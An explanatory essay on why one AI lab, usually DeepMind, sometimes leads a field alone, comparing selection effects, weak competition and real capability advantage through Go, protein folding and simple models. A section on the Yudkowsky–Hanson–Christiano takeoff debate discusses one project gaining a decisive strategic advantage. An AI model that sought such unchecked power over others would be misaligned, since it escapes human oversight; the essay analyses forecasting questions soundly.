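# Why one AI team sometimes leads a field alone: selection, weak competition or real advantage

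## Single-team leads in AI and three ways to explain them

In most areas of artificial intelligence, several teams work on the same problem and get fairly similar results. Now and then there is a single-team lead, a period in which one team's system clearly outperforms every other team's on the same task. People who write about such leads usually have two in mind, one in the board game Go and one in protein structure prediction. Google's DeepMind held both.

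Computer scientists have written Go programs since 1968, but for more than four decades none could beat a professional player on equal terms. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about the future of AI. No other team had a program to match a later version, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and passed the best human players after three days.

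A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists want to compute the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and since 1994 they have compared their methods in CASP, a contest held every two years. AlQuraishi (2020), a computational biologist who had been working on the same problem, counted in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of the 97 targets in the 2020 contest. Other teams are prominent today. In November 2026 a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by Mao and Yang (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that the open-source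 tool ESMFold2 has produced an atlas of structures that goes well beyond AlphaFold's.

### Measuring a lead

"Far ahead" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about these cases comes from running them together.

The score gap is the difference in measured performance between the best and second-best teams at a given time. In the Protein Structure Prediction Center's official ranking of the 2020 protein contest, AlphaFold 2 has a total of 244.0 and the runner-up, the Baker group, has 90.8. Another entry from the Baker group came third, less than two points behind its first. The size of a score gap depends on the scale. The contest totals are sums of z-scores, which measure how far an entry is above the average entry on each target, divided by the spread among the entries. The same margin in accuracy therefore produces a bigger score gap when the other entries are closer together.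 Such a total measures how much the winner stood out from the other entrants more than how good its predictions were.

Catch-up time is the time between the leader's result and the first comparable result by a rival. It is the easiest of the measures to understand but often the hardest to determine, because someone has to decide which results are comparable. Until a rival matches the result, observers know only that the catch-up time is longer than the time that has already passed. Even if a rival matches each of the leader's results exactly a year late, the gap between their scores will grow if the leader improves by more each year than it did the year before.

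Lead over trend compares a result with the past of its own field. It is the number of years of earlier progress that the result represents, whether or not rivals soon match it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the arithmetic:

lead over trend = (new score − last score) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − (years since the last score)

In an illustration from AI Impacts, a quantity starts at 600 units and grows by two units a year until, five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts considers a jump of ten years substantial and one of a hundred large. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group argues that both seem rare in measures people care about. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,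 is a system about as capable as a person across most mental work.) The same page gives the example of a sudden improvement in chess programs in 2007, which was worth a bit over five years.

The calculation takes a good deal of judgement because the researcher must choose the trend. If progress has been accelerating, fitting a straight line will give a longer lead than fitting an exponential. With only a few scattered data points, almost any new result will fall off the trend line. AI Impacts therefore reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend.

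When there are too few past results to show a trend, an expert's forecast can be a rough substitute. In 2018, AlQuraishi expected that most predictions would not pass 90 on the contest's 100-point accuracy scale until the late 2020s. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 in 2020. The next best group did about as well as AlQuraishi had expected the field to do by then. But a forecast is one person's opinion, and an expert surprised by a result may just have been too pessimistic.

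An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the best score on a test has been rising by two points a year and now stands at 50. A year later, one team publishes a score of 72 and its nearest rival has reached 52, so the score gap is 20 points. The new result is 22 points above the old record, which is eleven years of progress at the old rate made in one year, so it is ten years ahead of trend. The rival then rebuilds the method from the leader's paper and also scores 72, a year after the leader did, so the catch-up time is one year. The score gap has closed, but the leader's result is still ten years ahead of trend, because that figure compares it with the field's earlier progress and doesn't depend on what the rival does later.

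Suppose the first team had published a score of 54 instead. That would be a small lead, one year ahead of trend with a gap of two points. But if all the rivals lose interest in the test and none reaches 54 for another six years, the catch-up time is six years, much longer than in the first case. A long catch-up time may mean that the leader had something others could not copy, or only that others had moved on to other work.

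A large lead over the trend can be evidence that AI can improve with little warning. But showing that one team could hold an advantage over all the others requires both a large score gap and a catch-up time long enough for the team to use its advantage.

### Three explanations

One explanation is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases we see were chosen in a way related to their outcome. A laboratory free to choose its problems will tend to pick those where it expects its methods to produce a leap, and observers remember the leaps better than the projects that ended level with everyone else's. AI Impacts, which researches the subject, says its own collection of cases is probably skewed towards large jumps because it went looking for them. Unlike the other explanations, selection cannot account for any individual lead, because choosing a problem does not by itself put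 a team ahead on it. It can explain why the famous examples contain so many large leads, and why they are a poor guide to how often such leads happen.

Another explanation is that few other teams were trying hard, because there was little to gain. A serious rival is a team with enough people, computing power and intent to have a real chance of matching the result. A field may have dozens of participants but hardly any serious rivals if most are academics with small budgets or programmers working in their spare time. This is most likely in a prestige field, where being first brings fame but coming second, or selling the result, brings little. For example, the first program to beat the world's best Go player made news worldwide, but a company would have struggled to justify to its shareholders spending the same money to build the second. On this account, a large lead shows how little others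 had put into the problem, and it might have disappeared quickly if they'd had a reason to compete.

The remaining explanation is that the leader had a capability advantage, meaning better methods, engineering, staff or computing power that would put it ahead even of well-funded rivals. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested two things that might be stopping others from building their own AlphaGo Zero. Google had its own chips for training neural networks, which were not generally available, and DeepMind had gathered people who knew how to get results from ideas that were already public. If the second suggestion is right, a rival with access to the same papers could still fall short.

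These explanations are compatible and may well reinforce one another. A laboratory may choose a problem because no serious rival is working on it, in which case selection and weak competition both contribute to its lead. It may also have a real advantage in skill that looks enormous only because no comparable team has entered the field. The useful question is how much each explanation contributes.

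Firms may stay out of a contest for reasons other than lack of reward. The computing power may be too expensive, hardly anyone may have the necessary skills, the leader may have kept the project secret, or nobody else may believe the problem is ready to be solved. Some of these reasons are hard to separate from a capability advantage. If other teams stayed away from Go because they lacked Google's chips, then the chips reduced the competition and would also have helped Google to beat it. The clearest way to separate the explanations is to imagine that several rich firms had joined at the start, each determined to win. Whatever part of the lead would have survived came from capability, and the rest came from weak competition. Nobody can rerun the history of Go, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as what happened in fields where strong rivals did compete.

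### Why the question matters

The argument about these cases grew out of an older one about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Yudkowsky, who works on the dangers of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky's view became known as "foom", for a system that improves so fast that it outpaces everything else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended a revised version of the gradual view in a 2018 essay and debated Yudkowsky in 2021. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) is a readable account of both debates.

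Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence that one laboratory can pull far ahead of all the others. He expects that once AI becomes general enough, a single project could outrun the rest of the world in the same way.

Hanson expects AI to develop more like the Industrial Revolution, through many improvements by many people, with no team very far ahead. He thinks one program's success at one game is weak evidence about systems that would have to do almost everything an economy needs.

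Christiano expects every very powerful AI system to follow one that was slightly less powerful and already valuable. He therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. He does not think AlphaGo shows what will happen once AI attracts enormous investment. Alexander notes that Christiano still gives a sudden transformation about a one-in-three chance.

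Much practical planning depends on who is right. If AI advances suddenly and in one place, Alexander explains, there will be little warning, and any method for keeping it safe must be ready beforehand, without trials on systems nearly as powerful. Whoever runs the leading project would have extraordinary control over what follows. If progress is gradual, people can learn from weaker systems and governments have time to react, but no single actor is in charge, and the outcome depends on the usual competition between companies and states. The more gradual the change people expect, the more reason they have to work on steering governments and companies, and the less reason to settle every technical detail in advance. AI Impacts similarly says that one party would probably need a large jump in progress to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against everyone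 else. The group found none of the arguments for expecting such a jump convincing, but considers the matter open.

The dispute is about how suddenly AI will improve and how far the improvement will be confined to one project. Either could happen without the other. For example, several companies could make the same leap within weeks of one another, which would give the world little warning but leave nobody in sole control. Go and protein structure prediction seem to bear on both questions, which is probably why they come up so often, but the three explanations help to answer only the second.

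The three explanations lead to different expectations for a field that many rich firms contest. One such field today is general-purpose models, the AI models built to do many kinds of work, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. If selection is the main explanation, a large lead should be about as rare there as in any other field that nobody picked out for its result, and much rarer than the famous cases suggest. If the leads came from a shortage of rivals with something to gain, the score gap should stay small and the catch-up time short, because the reward attracts serious rivals and keeps them there. If the leads came from a real capability advantage, one firm should be able to stay well ahead of competitors that spend just as much, for as long as they cannot copy or buy whatever makes it better.

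## How choosing the problem and remembering the wins creates apparent leads

Three kinds of selection favour large leads. A laboratory chooses its problems, it decides which results to publicise, and other people remember only some of those results. Choosing a problem well gives the lab a real lead on that problem, while publicity and memory only affect which leads people have heard of.

### How DeepMind chooses

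Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has been open about the choice of problems. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, the slides for a Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) described what makes a problem suitable for AI. It should have far too many possible solutions to check one at a time. It should have a clear objective, so that a program can tell a better solution from a worse one. And it should come with plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

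Go fits well because the board allows about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, every game has a winner, and a program that knows the rules can generate as many practice games as its computing budget allows. Protein structure prediction fits too. A typical protein could in principle take some 10³⁰⁰ shapes, the CASP contest scores each prediction against a measured structure, and by the time DeepMind trained its system, experimenters had put about 170,000 structures into a public database. Hassabis adds that the field had made little progress for a decade before DeepMind arrived. Good data, an agreed score and stalled progress are close to ideal conditions for beating a field's past trend by a wide margin.

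Hassabis gives the same conditions in the published conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), and adds a preference for "root node" problems, whose solution opens up new branches of research. He names protein folding, fusion, weather, materials and fundamental mathematics, and says that "all of the problems we try to work on have those characteristics".

Hassabis's conditions pick out problems that suit AI, but any lab with similar methods could have used the same list. They explain why DeepMind's results were so far above the earlier trend in each field better than they explain why no rival had similar results. Hassabis also set out the conditions after AlphaGo and AlphaFold had succeeded, and a list drawn up afterwards will tend to fit the winners. To judge how well the conditions predict a lead, we would need to know what happened to all the other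 projects that met them.

### What each filter is worth

To estimate how large these effects could be, suppose that a lab's advantage over its best rival varies from field to field along a normal bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, which measures how widely the advantage varies. Suppose also that the results in different fields are independent. The lab is then ahead in half of the fields and is no better than its rivals overall.

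If an observer looks back over 20 fields and talks only about the one where the lab did best, the expected lead in that field is about 1.87s, the average of the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve. The expected lead grows slowly with the number of fields, from about 1.54s for ten to 2.25s for fifty.

The observer has the benefit of hindsight. A lab choosing where to work has only a forecast, and its advantage in any field is partly what it forecast and partly luck:

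advantage = s × (r × forecast + √(1 − r²) × luck)

Here r is the correlation between forecast and outcome, and both forecast and luck have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The lab picks the field with the highest forecast, which averages 1.87 when there are 20 fields to choose from. Luck in that field still averages zero, because the lab couldn't see it when choosing. The expected lead is therefore r × 1.87s. A lab with middling forecasting ability (r = 0.5) can expect a real lead of about 0.93s, half of what perfect hindsight would give.

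If the lab chose fields at random and announced only those where it came out ahead, the announced leads would average about 0.80s, even though its average lead across all fields was zero.

If observers singled out a lead in hindsight, only because it was the largest of many, the lab's expected lead in a new field picked at random is zero. But a lab that can forecast its own advantage will again have an expected lead of 0.93s whenever it can choose from 20 new fields. It could win repeatedly without being better than its rivals in general. A contest it did not choose would be a much better test of its general ability.

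The true mean may still be above zero. If the lab has a general advantage of m in every field, the best of 20 will show m + 1.87s, and nobody can tell from that one result how much of it is m. The average over everything the lab tried would reveal m, so the projects that nobody talks about are worth counting.

### Counting DeepMind's projects

In its publicity, Google DeepMind lists twelve projects on its science page under the heading "Breakthroughs", without saying how rivals did. Its history page adds games and programming, and the Nobel slides add several more scientific papers.

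The table takes twelve projects from these lists, with at least one from each of nine areas: games, proteins, weather, programming, fusion, materials, chip layout, mathematics and genomics. It leaves out speech, medical imaging, quantum physics and general-purpose models. It also leaves out the newest work on Google's *Our latest research breakthroughs*, such as the WeatherNext 3 forecasting model and the AlphaGenome Atlas, because rivals have not yet had a year to respond. A match means that a rival caught up within a year. The verdicts rest on well-known results, not a systematic search, so "none known" does not mean that none exists.

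| Project | Year | Task | Did a rival match it within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Go | Disputed. Tencent's Fine Art was beating leading professionals online, but AlphaGo had improved by then |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | The video game StarCraft II | None known |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | Protein structure | Disputed. The Baker group's RoseTTAFold came close in 2021 but was less accurate |
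| AlphaChip | 2021 | Chip layout | Disputed. Outside researchers doubt that it beat existing methods, and Google stands by it |
| AlphaCode | 2022 | Programming contests | None known |
| Plasma control | 2022 | Fusion | None known, and no shared test exists |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | Faster matrix multiplication | In part. Two mathematicians improved on one of its records within days |
| AlphaMissense | 2023 | Spotting harmful mutations | Disputed. Illumina released PrimateAI-3D a few months earlier, and the ranking depends on the test |
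| GraphCast | 2023 | Weather | Yes, by Huawei's Pangu-Weather |
| GNoME | 2023 | New materials | In part. Meta's models did better in 2024 on a benchmark for predicting stable crystals |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | Olympiad mathematics | Yes. OpenAI announced a gold-medal score days before the year was up |
| AlphaGenome | 2025 | Effects of changes in DNA | Unclear, because rival models cover different tasks |

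Rivals at least partly matched four of the twelve. Three had no known match, and the other five are disputed or unclear. So DeepMind stayed alone for a year in three to eight cases, depending on how those five are resolved.

That range is wide, but even the top of it is much less impressive than the two famous cases suggest, and those two are among the disputed ones. At least one of the three unmatched projects is little evidence of skill, because a team needs an experimental reactor to repeat the fusion result.

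The count also overstates DeepMind's share of large leads, because it uses a list that the company had already selected for publicity. Google DeepMind's history page describes AlphaGo as "a decade ahead of its time" and mentions no project that failed or only matched other labs' work. Any lab of that size will have abandoned some projects, and including them would lower the share of large leads. The number of abandoned projects is not public.

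### One earthquake or two

Memory is harder to measure than publicity, but AlphaGo's reputation as a surprise suggests how it works. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, repeats that the program reached its goal a decade before many experts thought possible. Some experts had made such forecasts, including Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. But nobody had surveyed the field properly, and other researchers had said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic before DeepMind announced its first win over a professional. People now repeat the forecasts that make the result look most surprising.

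AlphaGo Zero is famous for its outcome, and Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how much to conclude from it. The program used nothing that people had learned about Go over centuries and played better without it. This suggested to Yudkowsky that one good design could matter more than a great deal of accumulated knowledge. Hanson replied that one big advance in AI should hardly change anyone's estimate of how AI advances, just as one big earthquake should hardly change their estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur. He added that two big ones in a row would be stronger evidence.

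An example with invented numbers shows why the second event is much stronger evidence. Suppose one project in 20 produces a huge lead on a smooth view of AI, while one in five does on a lumpy view, where progress comes in a few large steps. A huge lead from a project picked at random is then four times as likely on the lumpy view. AlphaGo was not picked at random, though, and if observers would have focused on whichever of 20 projects did best, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the 20 produces a huge lead. That chance is 64 per cent on the smooth view and 99 per cent on the lumpy one, so the evidence favours the lumpy view by only about 1.5 to one. If observers then name the next project in advance and it also produces a huge lead, that second result favours the lumpy view by the full four to one. Together, the two results favour it by about six to one.

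AlphaFold is the natural candidate for the second earthquake. Hassabis says DeepMind turned to protein folding after Go, and the lab first entered the contest in 2018. Feldman (2018), in *DeepMind Stops Playing Games, Debuts AI Software for Predicting Protein Structures*, reports that its entry gave the most accurate structure for 25 of 43 proteins, while the second-placed team managed 3. But DeepMind chose the problem, which weakens the evidence. If a careful choice raises the chance of a huge lead to one in five on the smooth view and one in two on the lumpy view, the second event multiplies the odds by 2.5 instead of four, and the total falls to about four to one. That still favours the lumpy view, and it is more evidence than Hanson had when he wrote.

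Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much the same could be said of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wrote that their simple standard design, with a great deal of computing power, beat all sorts of specialised programs. This example supports the idea that AI can advance in large steps, but gives less support to the idea that one team can keep the lead, because the big step came from a different lab.

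The earthquake comparison also has a weakness. Seismologists have records of many earthquakes, so they know roughly how often large ones occur, and one more hardly changes their estimate. Nobody has a comparable record of AI projects. And a single lead as large as AlphaGo's is enough to reject a theory that holds such leads are almost impossible.

Hanson's theory allows for such cases. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he grants that AlphaGo was a lump and does not fit a picture in which all teams always progress equally. But he thinks it fits the unevenness of the previous 70 years of computing. He compares this unevenness with the record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. That record is not quite smooth, but its largest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement.

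### Hanson's citation test

Hanson also proposed using existing citation data to test whether AI advances in larger steps than other fields. Researchers cite important papers more than minor ones, so if it does, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson expected that citations to recent machine learning papers would instead be spread much as they are in any other field.

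He could hope to see an unusually lumpy field stand out because citation patterns are otherwise so similar across fields. Raw citation counts vary enormously. A paper with 100 citations is about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But in *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, and the 14 fields they studied fell on nearly the same curve.

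Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the exercise with about 750,000 papers from 1999 in 184 fields and found less uniformity across fields than that. They measured what share of each field's papers ranked in the top tenth of all papers by adjusted citations. If every field had the same distribution, the share would be close to 10 per cent everywhere, and chance would put about 13 fields outside the range from 9 to 11 per cent. They found 55 outside it, including crystallography at 7 per cent and the study of paper and wood at 14. Much of the variation comes from papers that nobody cites. Without them, 23 fields fall outside the range, against 14 expected by chance. The differences are also much larger when researchers count citations over three years instead of ten, which makes a test of AI harder because the interesting papers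 are recent.

Golosovsky (2020), in *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, argues that citation distributions are similar across fields because papers' appeal to other researchers follows much the same distribution everywhere. He attributes the differences to how news of a paper spreads, which varies by discipline. So if AI did have unusually unequal citations, the reason might be that AI researchers all hear about the same papers at once.

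Hanson himself also raised an objection to the logic of the test, which is that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field and not on the size of the advance. Every field would then show the same pattern, however lumpy its progress. He thought this unlikely and suggested patents as a further check. Readers of his proposal pointed out that companies may keep their most important work secret. Hanson answered that people who call AI lumpy base their case on published results, so published results are a fair test of it. Another reader gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, where many improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield until somebody combined them and it went from zero to 22 kilotons. If AI works like that, research could look smooth in the citations while performance jumps.

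A more basic problem with using citations to identify a single-team lead is that a heavily cited idea has spread, which is close to the opposite of an advantage that one team keeps to itself. Bela reports that, according to an analysis by the journal *Nature*, the most-cited scientific paper of this century is a 2016 paper by four researchers then at Microsoft Research Asia. It introduced deep residual learning, a way to train neural networks with many more layers, and it collected its citations because everyone else could use the method. The paper is a very large lump by Hanson's measure, although its raw citation count is partly due to the large number of people who now work on AI.

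Later measurements are some evidence against Hanson's expectation, but they don't settle the matter. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured citation inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when a single paper gets nearly all of them. The coefficient stayed at about 0.60 until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to a peak of 0.69 and later fell slightly.

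That is a clear change in the direction a lumpier field would produce. But Lu and colleagues looked only at citations in computer science, so they cannot say whether it became more unequal than other subjects, which is what Hanson asked. They also offer another explanation, that attention has narrowed. More than half of the researchers who changed topic within computer science moved into AI, and people working on one topic tend to cite the same few papers whether or not those papers contain larger advances. Gini coefficients are also hard to compare between studies. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) used a different method and put the coefficient for journal papers at 0.73, higher than the recent peak, well before the present boom.

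The closest thing to a comparison across fields is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which measures papers that use AI against other papers in the same discipline. Citations were more unequal among the AI papers in every discipline examined, with the top fifth receiving about 80 per cent of the total. But most of these papers apply AI to other subjects, and Hanson asked about research on AI itself. On balance, citations to AI work seem somewhat more concentrated than he expected. For the reasons above, that is only weak evidence that AI advances are larger, and almost no evidence that a single team can hold on to them.

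### What selection needs to work on

Every figure in the earlier arithmetic is a multiple of s. If the teams were equally good in every field, s would be zero, and even the best of 20 fields, or of a thousand, would show no lead.

This makes the explanation testable. Suppose a lab beats its best rival by 20 points on some scale, and someone proposes that this is merely the largest lead among 20 fields. For 20 points to be the expected largest lead, s must be nearly 11 points. The gap between the lab and its best rival should then exceed 11 points in about a third of all fields, with the rival ahead in half of those. If the other fields turn out to be close races, the famous lead needs some further explanation, because on a bell curve the largest of 20 leads exceeds 3s less than 3 per cent of the time.

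DeepMind's record doesn't allow a proper calculation, because nobody can convert a margin in Go and a margin in weather forecasting into the same units. Judging by the count, though, the lab's results against its rivals seem to have varied a great deal. Others had matched some of its methods before it published them, while nobody is known to have matched a few of them for a year. With that much variation, selecting the best results could create a large apparent lead, but selection doesn't explain why the gaps existed.

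## How the number of serious rivals sets the size of a lead

Picking the best of many fields can only turn up a large lead if some leads are already large. A lead might be large because the leader had few serious rivals. Two simple models, one for catch-up time and one for the score gap, show how much the number of serious rivals can explain.

### How long the winner stays alone

Suppose n teams are working towards the same result, such as a program that can beat the world's best Go player. Each succeeds at an average rate of r per year, whatever the others do and however long it has already been trying. Once one team has succeeded, n − 1 are still at work, and together they succeed at a rate of (n − 1)r. This gives

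expected catch-up time = 1 ÷ ((n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.25, a team working alone needs four years on average. The expected catch-up time is then four years with two teams, one year with five, and 0.4 years (about five months) with eleven, so the first few rivals account for most of the reduction.

These are averages, and luck matters a lot. With five equally good teams, the winner has a 37 per cent chance of being alone for more than a year and a 14 per cent chance for more than two. A lead of about a year is therefore weak evidence that the winner was better than the rest.

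The formula does not include the winner's own speed. A team ten times as fast as the others will usually win, and win early, but the wait for a second success depends only on the sum of the remaining teams' rates. Ten hobbyists who each succeed at a rate of 0.025 per year have the same combined rate as one serious rival at 0.25, so a leader with ten rivals can still have an expected catch-up time of four years. A long catch-up time means that the rivals were few or slow. If they were also rich and determined, their slowness suggests that the leader had a capability advantage.

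The model's weakest assumption is that past work doesn't bring a team closer to success. Real projects go through stages. If a project has four stages that take a year each on average, a team still needs four years on average, but two teams that start together finish an average of about 2.2 years apart instead of four, because good luck in one stage tends to offset bad luck in another. A team that starts only after the leader has finished still has to complete all four stages.

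The leader's success can also change the rate at which rivals catch up. If the leader publishes its method and a lone rival's rate rises from 0.25 to 1 per year, the expected catch-up time falls from four years to one. If the rival instead decides there is no point in coming second, it may never catch up.

### How far apart the best two scores are

If the teams' scores at a given moment are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the expected gap between the best and second-best scores shrinks as teams join, but much more slowly than the catch-up time does. The table also shows two other score distributions for which the gap does not shrink.

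| Teams | Catch-up time at r = 0.25 | Gap, bell curve (standard deviations) | Gap, exponential (standard deviations) | Gap, power law (multiples of the lowest possible score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 years | 1.13 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1 year | 0.67 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5 months | 0.54 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2 weeks | 0.36 | 1 | 8.9 |

Going from two teams to a hundred divides the catch-up time by 99 but reduces the gap between the best and second-best scores on a bell curve by only about two thirds. More teams raise both scores. The gap narrows only because very high scores become rare so quickly on a bell curve that one team is unlikely to be far ahead of everyone else.

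If scores follow an exponential distribution, a team that has reached a high score is as likely to gain another ten points as a team that has reached a low one. The expected lead is then the same however many teams there are.

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme scores are even more common. In the power law used for the table, the lowest possible score is 1 and the chance of scoring above x is 1/x². The best score has a one-in-four chance of being at least twice the second-best, whatever the second-best score is and whether there are two teams or a hundred. The second-best score rises as teams join, so the gap in points grows.

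Scores roughly follow a bell curve when they depend on many small improvements that add up. The curve has a heavier tail when improvements multiply one another, or when one rare idea outweighs everything else. One team can then be far in front for a few months even in a crowded field. A shortage of rivals therefore explains a long catch-up time well, but explains a large score gap less reliably.

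### Who was building Go programs

Before AlphaGo, there were many Go programs, but they had very little money behind them. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) named fourteen programs. Individuals or pairs had developed nine of them, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and university groups had developed the other five. Until 2000, the Ing Cup tournament offered larger prizes to programs that could beat strong teenage trainees with smaller head starts.

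Go players measure strength roughly in stones, the extra pieces a weaker player gets on the board as a head start. One stone is about the difference between neighbouring amateur ranks. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and that faster computers could account for around half of this. That leaves perhaps half a stone a year for the ideas of everyone in the field combined.

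Plaat (2026) gives a less favorable account in *Learning to Play*, writing that programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo. The accounts may both be right, because Grace's figures stop in 2013. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) also describes the best programs as equal to very strong amateurs but behind professionals.

DeepMind's effort was much larger. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, has twenty authors. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores. Eleven months later, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in its match against Fan Hui, the European champion.

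By then, others had evidently noticed that neural networks would help. At Facebook, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had combined one with the usual search methods, and in a few months their program had gained two or three ranks on an online Go server to reach 5 dan, a strong amateur rank. Zen briefly played at around 7 dan on the same server in January 2016, reportedly after its developers added neural networks. But two researchers were a small commitment for a company like Facebook, so DeepMind had at most one serious rival.

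This was Christiano's main argument in the 2021 debate. He said DeepMind could make so much progress because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". He argued that where the result is worth a lot of money, many teams will already have made the easy improvements.

The extra chips DeepMind used during play explain only a small part of AlphaGo's lead. Silver and colleagues tested a smaller version on one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips, and it won 494 of 495 games against other programs. The large version had more than twenty times as many chips and beat the small one in 77 per cent of games, an advantage of a little less than one handicap stone. The rest of the lead came mainly from the trained networks, which had taken skilled people and a great deal of computing to produce. Nobody knows what the developers of Zen, a rival program, could have done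 with the same budget.

### How far ahead of trend AlphaGo Zero was

Christiano first estimated the lead in Go handicap stones. The best programs of 2012 were about 4 or 5 dan, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger. One of those stones came from extra computing power during play, so this version roughly matched the trend of one stone a year. AlphaGo Zero was about eight stones stronger still. Christiano put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, attributed about three of those to computing power, and settled on an estimate of five or six years ahead.

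Yudkowsky distrusted rank as a unit of progress because ranks get closer together near the top, so a step between two professionals may not mean the same as a step between two amateurs. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He also suspected that someone had searched after the event for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable, and he doubted that the programs of 2012 were as good as their ranks. He considered going from 5-dan amateur to top professional in four years an enormous leap.

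Christiano answered that the graph of earlier progress predated AlphaGo, so nobody had chosen it in hindsight. He used "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points. The gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the stronger player's expected chance of winning, which is about 75 per cent for a gap of 200 points. Silver and colleagues treat a gap of 230 points, or a 79 per cent chance of winning, as roughly one amateur rank.

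He then repeated the calculation in Elo points. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead of trend

He subtracted at least two years for the better hardware used during play. He subtracted more because DeepMind had rated the program largely on games against related programs, which tends to exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. That left seven to nine years. On reflection, he gave ten as his best guess and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

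It is hard to know how much to allow for self-play. At a difference of 3,200 points, the weaker program should win about one game in 100 million. Nobody can check that directly, so the rating depends on a chain of intermediate programs. One link in the chain looks sound. AI Impacts notes that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, which implies a difference of about 360 points, in line with DeepMind's ratings. But DeepMind built both programs, so the result does not show how either would have done against a strong program built by someone else.

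The estimate also depends on the starting point. DeepMind (2017) put Crazy Stone at about 1,900 points, and Silver and colleagues had counted it among the strongest commercial programs when they tested AlphaGo. If the best rivals were still at about 1,900 in late 2015, progress had stalled, as Plaat remembers. From that starting point, AlphaGo Zero gained about 3,300 points in two years, and Christiano's formula gives about 14 years before any corrections. Yudkowsky was right that the first estimate was too low, and ten years may also be a little low.

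All these figures combine several programs into one jump. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives a rating of 3,144 for the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015, 3,739 for the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's programs therefore improved by about 1,000 points a year, five times the old rate. The first step, from Crazy Stone's level to 3,144, was more than 1,200 points and came before DeepMind announced the project. Christiano remarked that when something seems to appear suddenly, it usually comes from a large private project that has kept quiet for a while. People inside the project see the separate steps that look like one jump to everyone else.

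### How soon rivals matched it

Rivals took a year or two at most to reach AlphaGo Zero's level. At their old rate of improvement, they would have needed until the late 2020s.

A rival program probably matched the March 2016 version of AlphaGo within about a year. In March 2017, Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, won the UEC Cup, a leading tournament for Go programs. It was already beating top professionals online. But by then DeepMind had a newer AlphaGo, which had won 60 online games in a row against leading players that January.

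DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Three months later, Fine Art beat Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone head start. In May 2018, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, which used DeepMind's published method and had won all 14 of its games against four leading Korean professionals. By the end of June 2019, David Wu had trained KataGo to play better than ELF OpenGo. The training took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips, while Facebook had used about 2,000 for two weeks.

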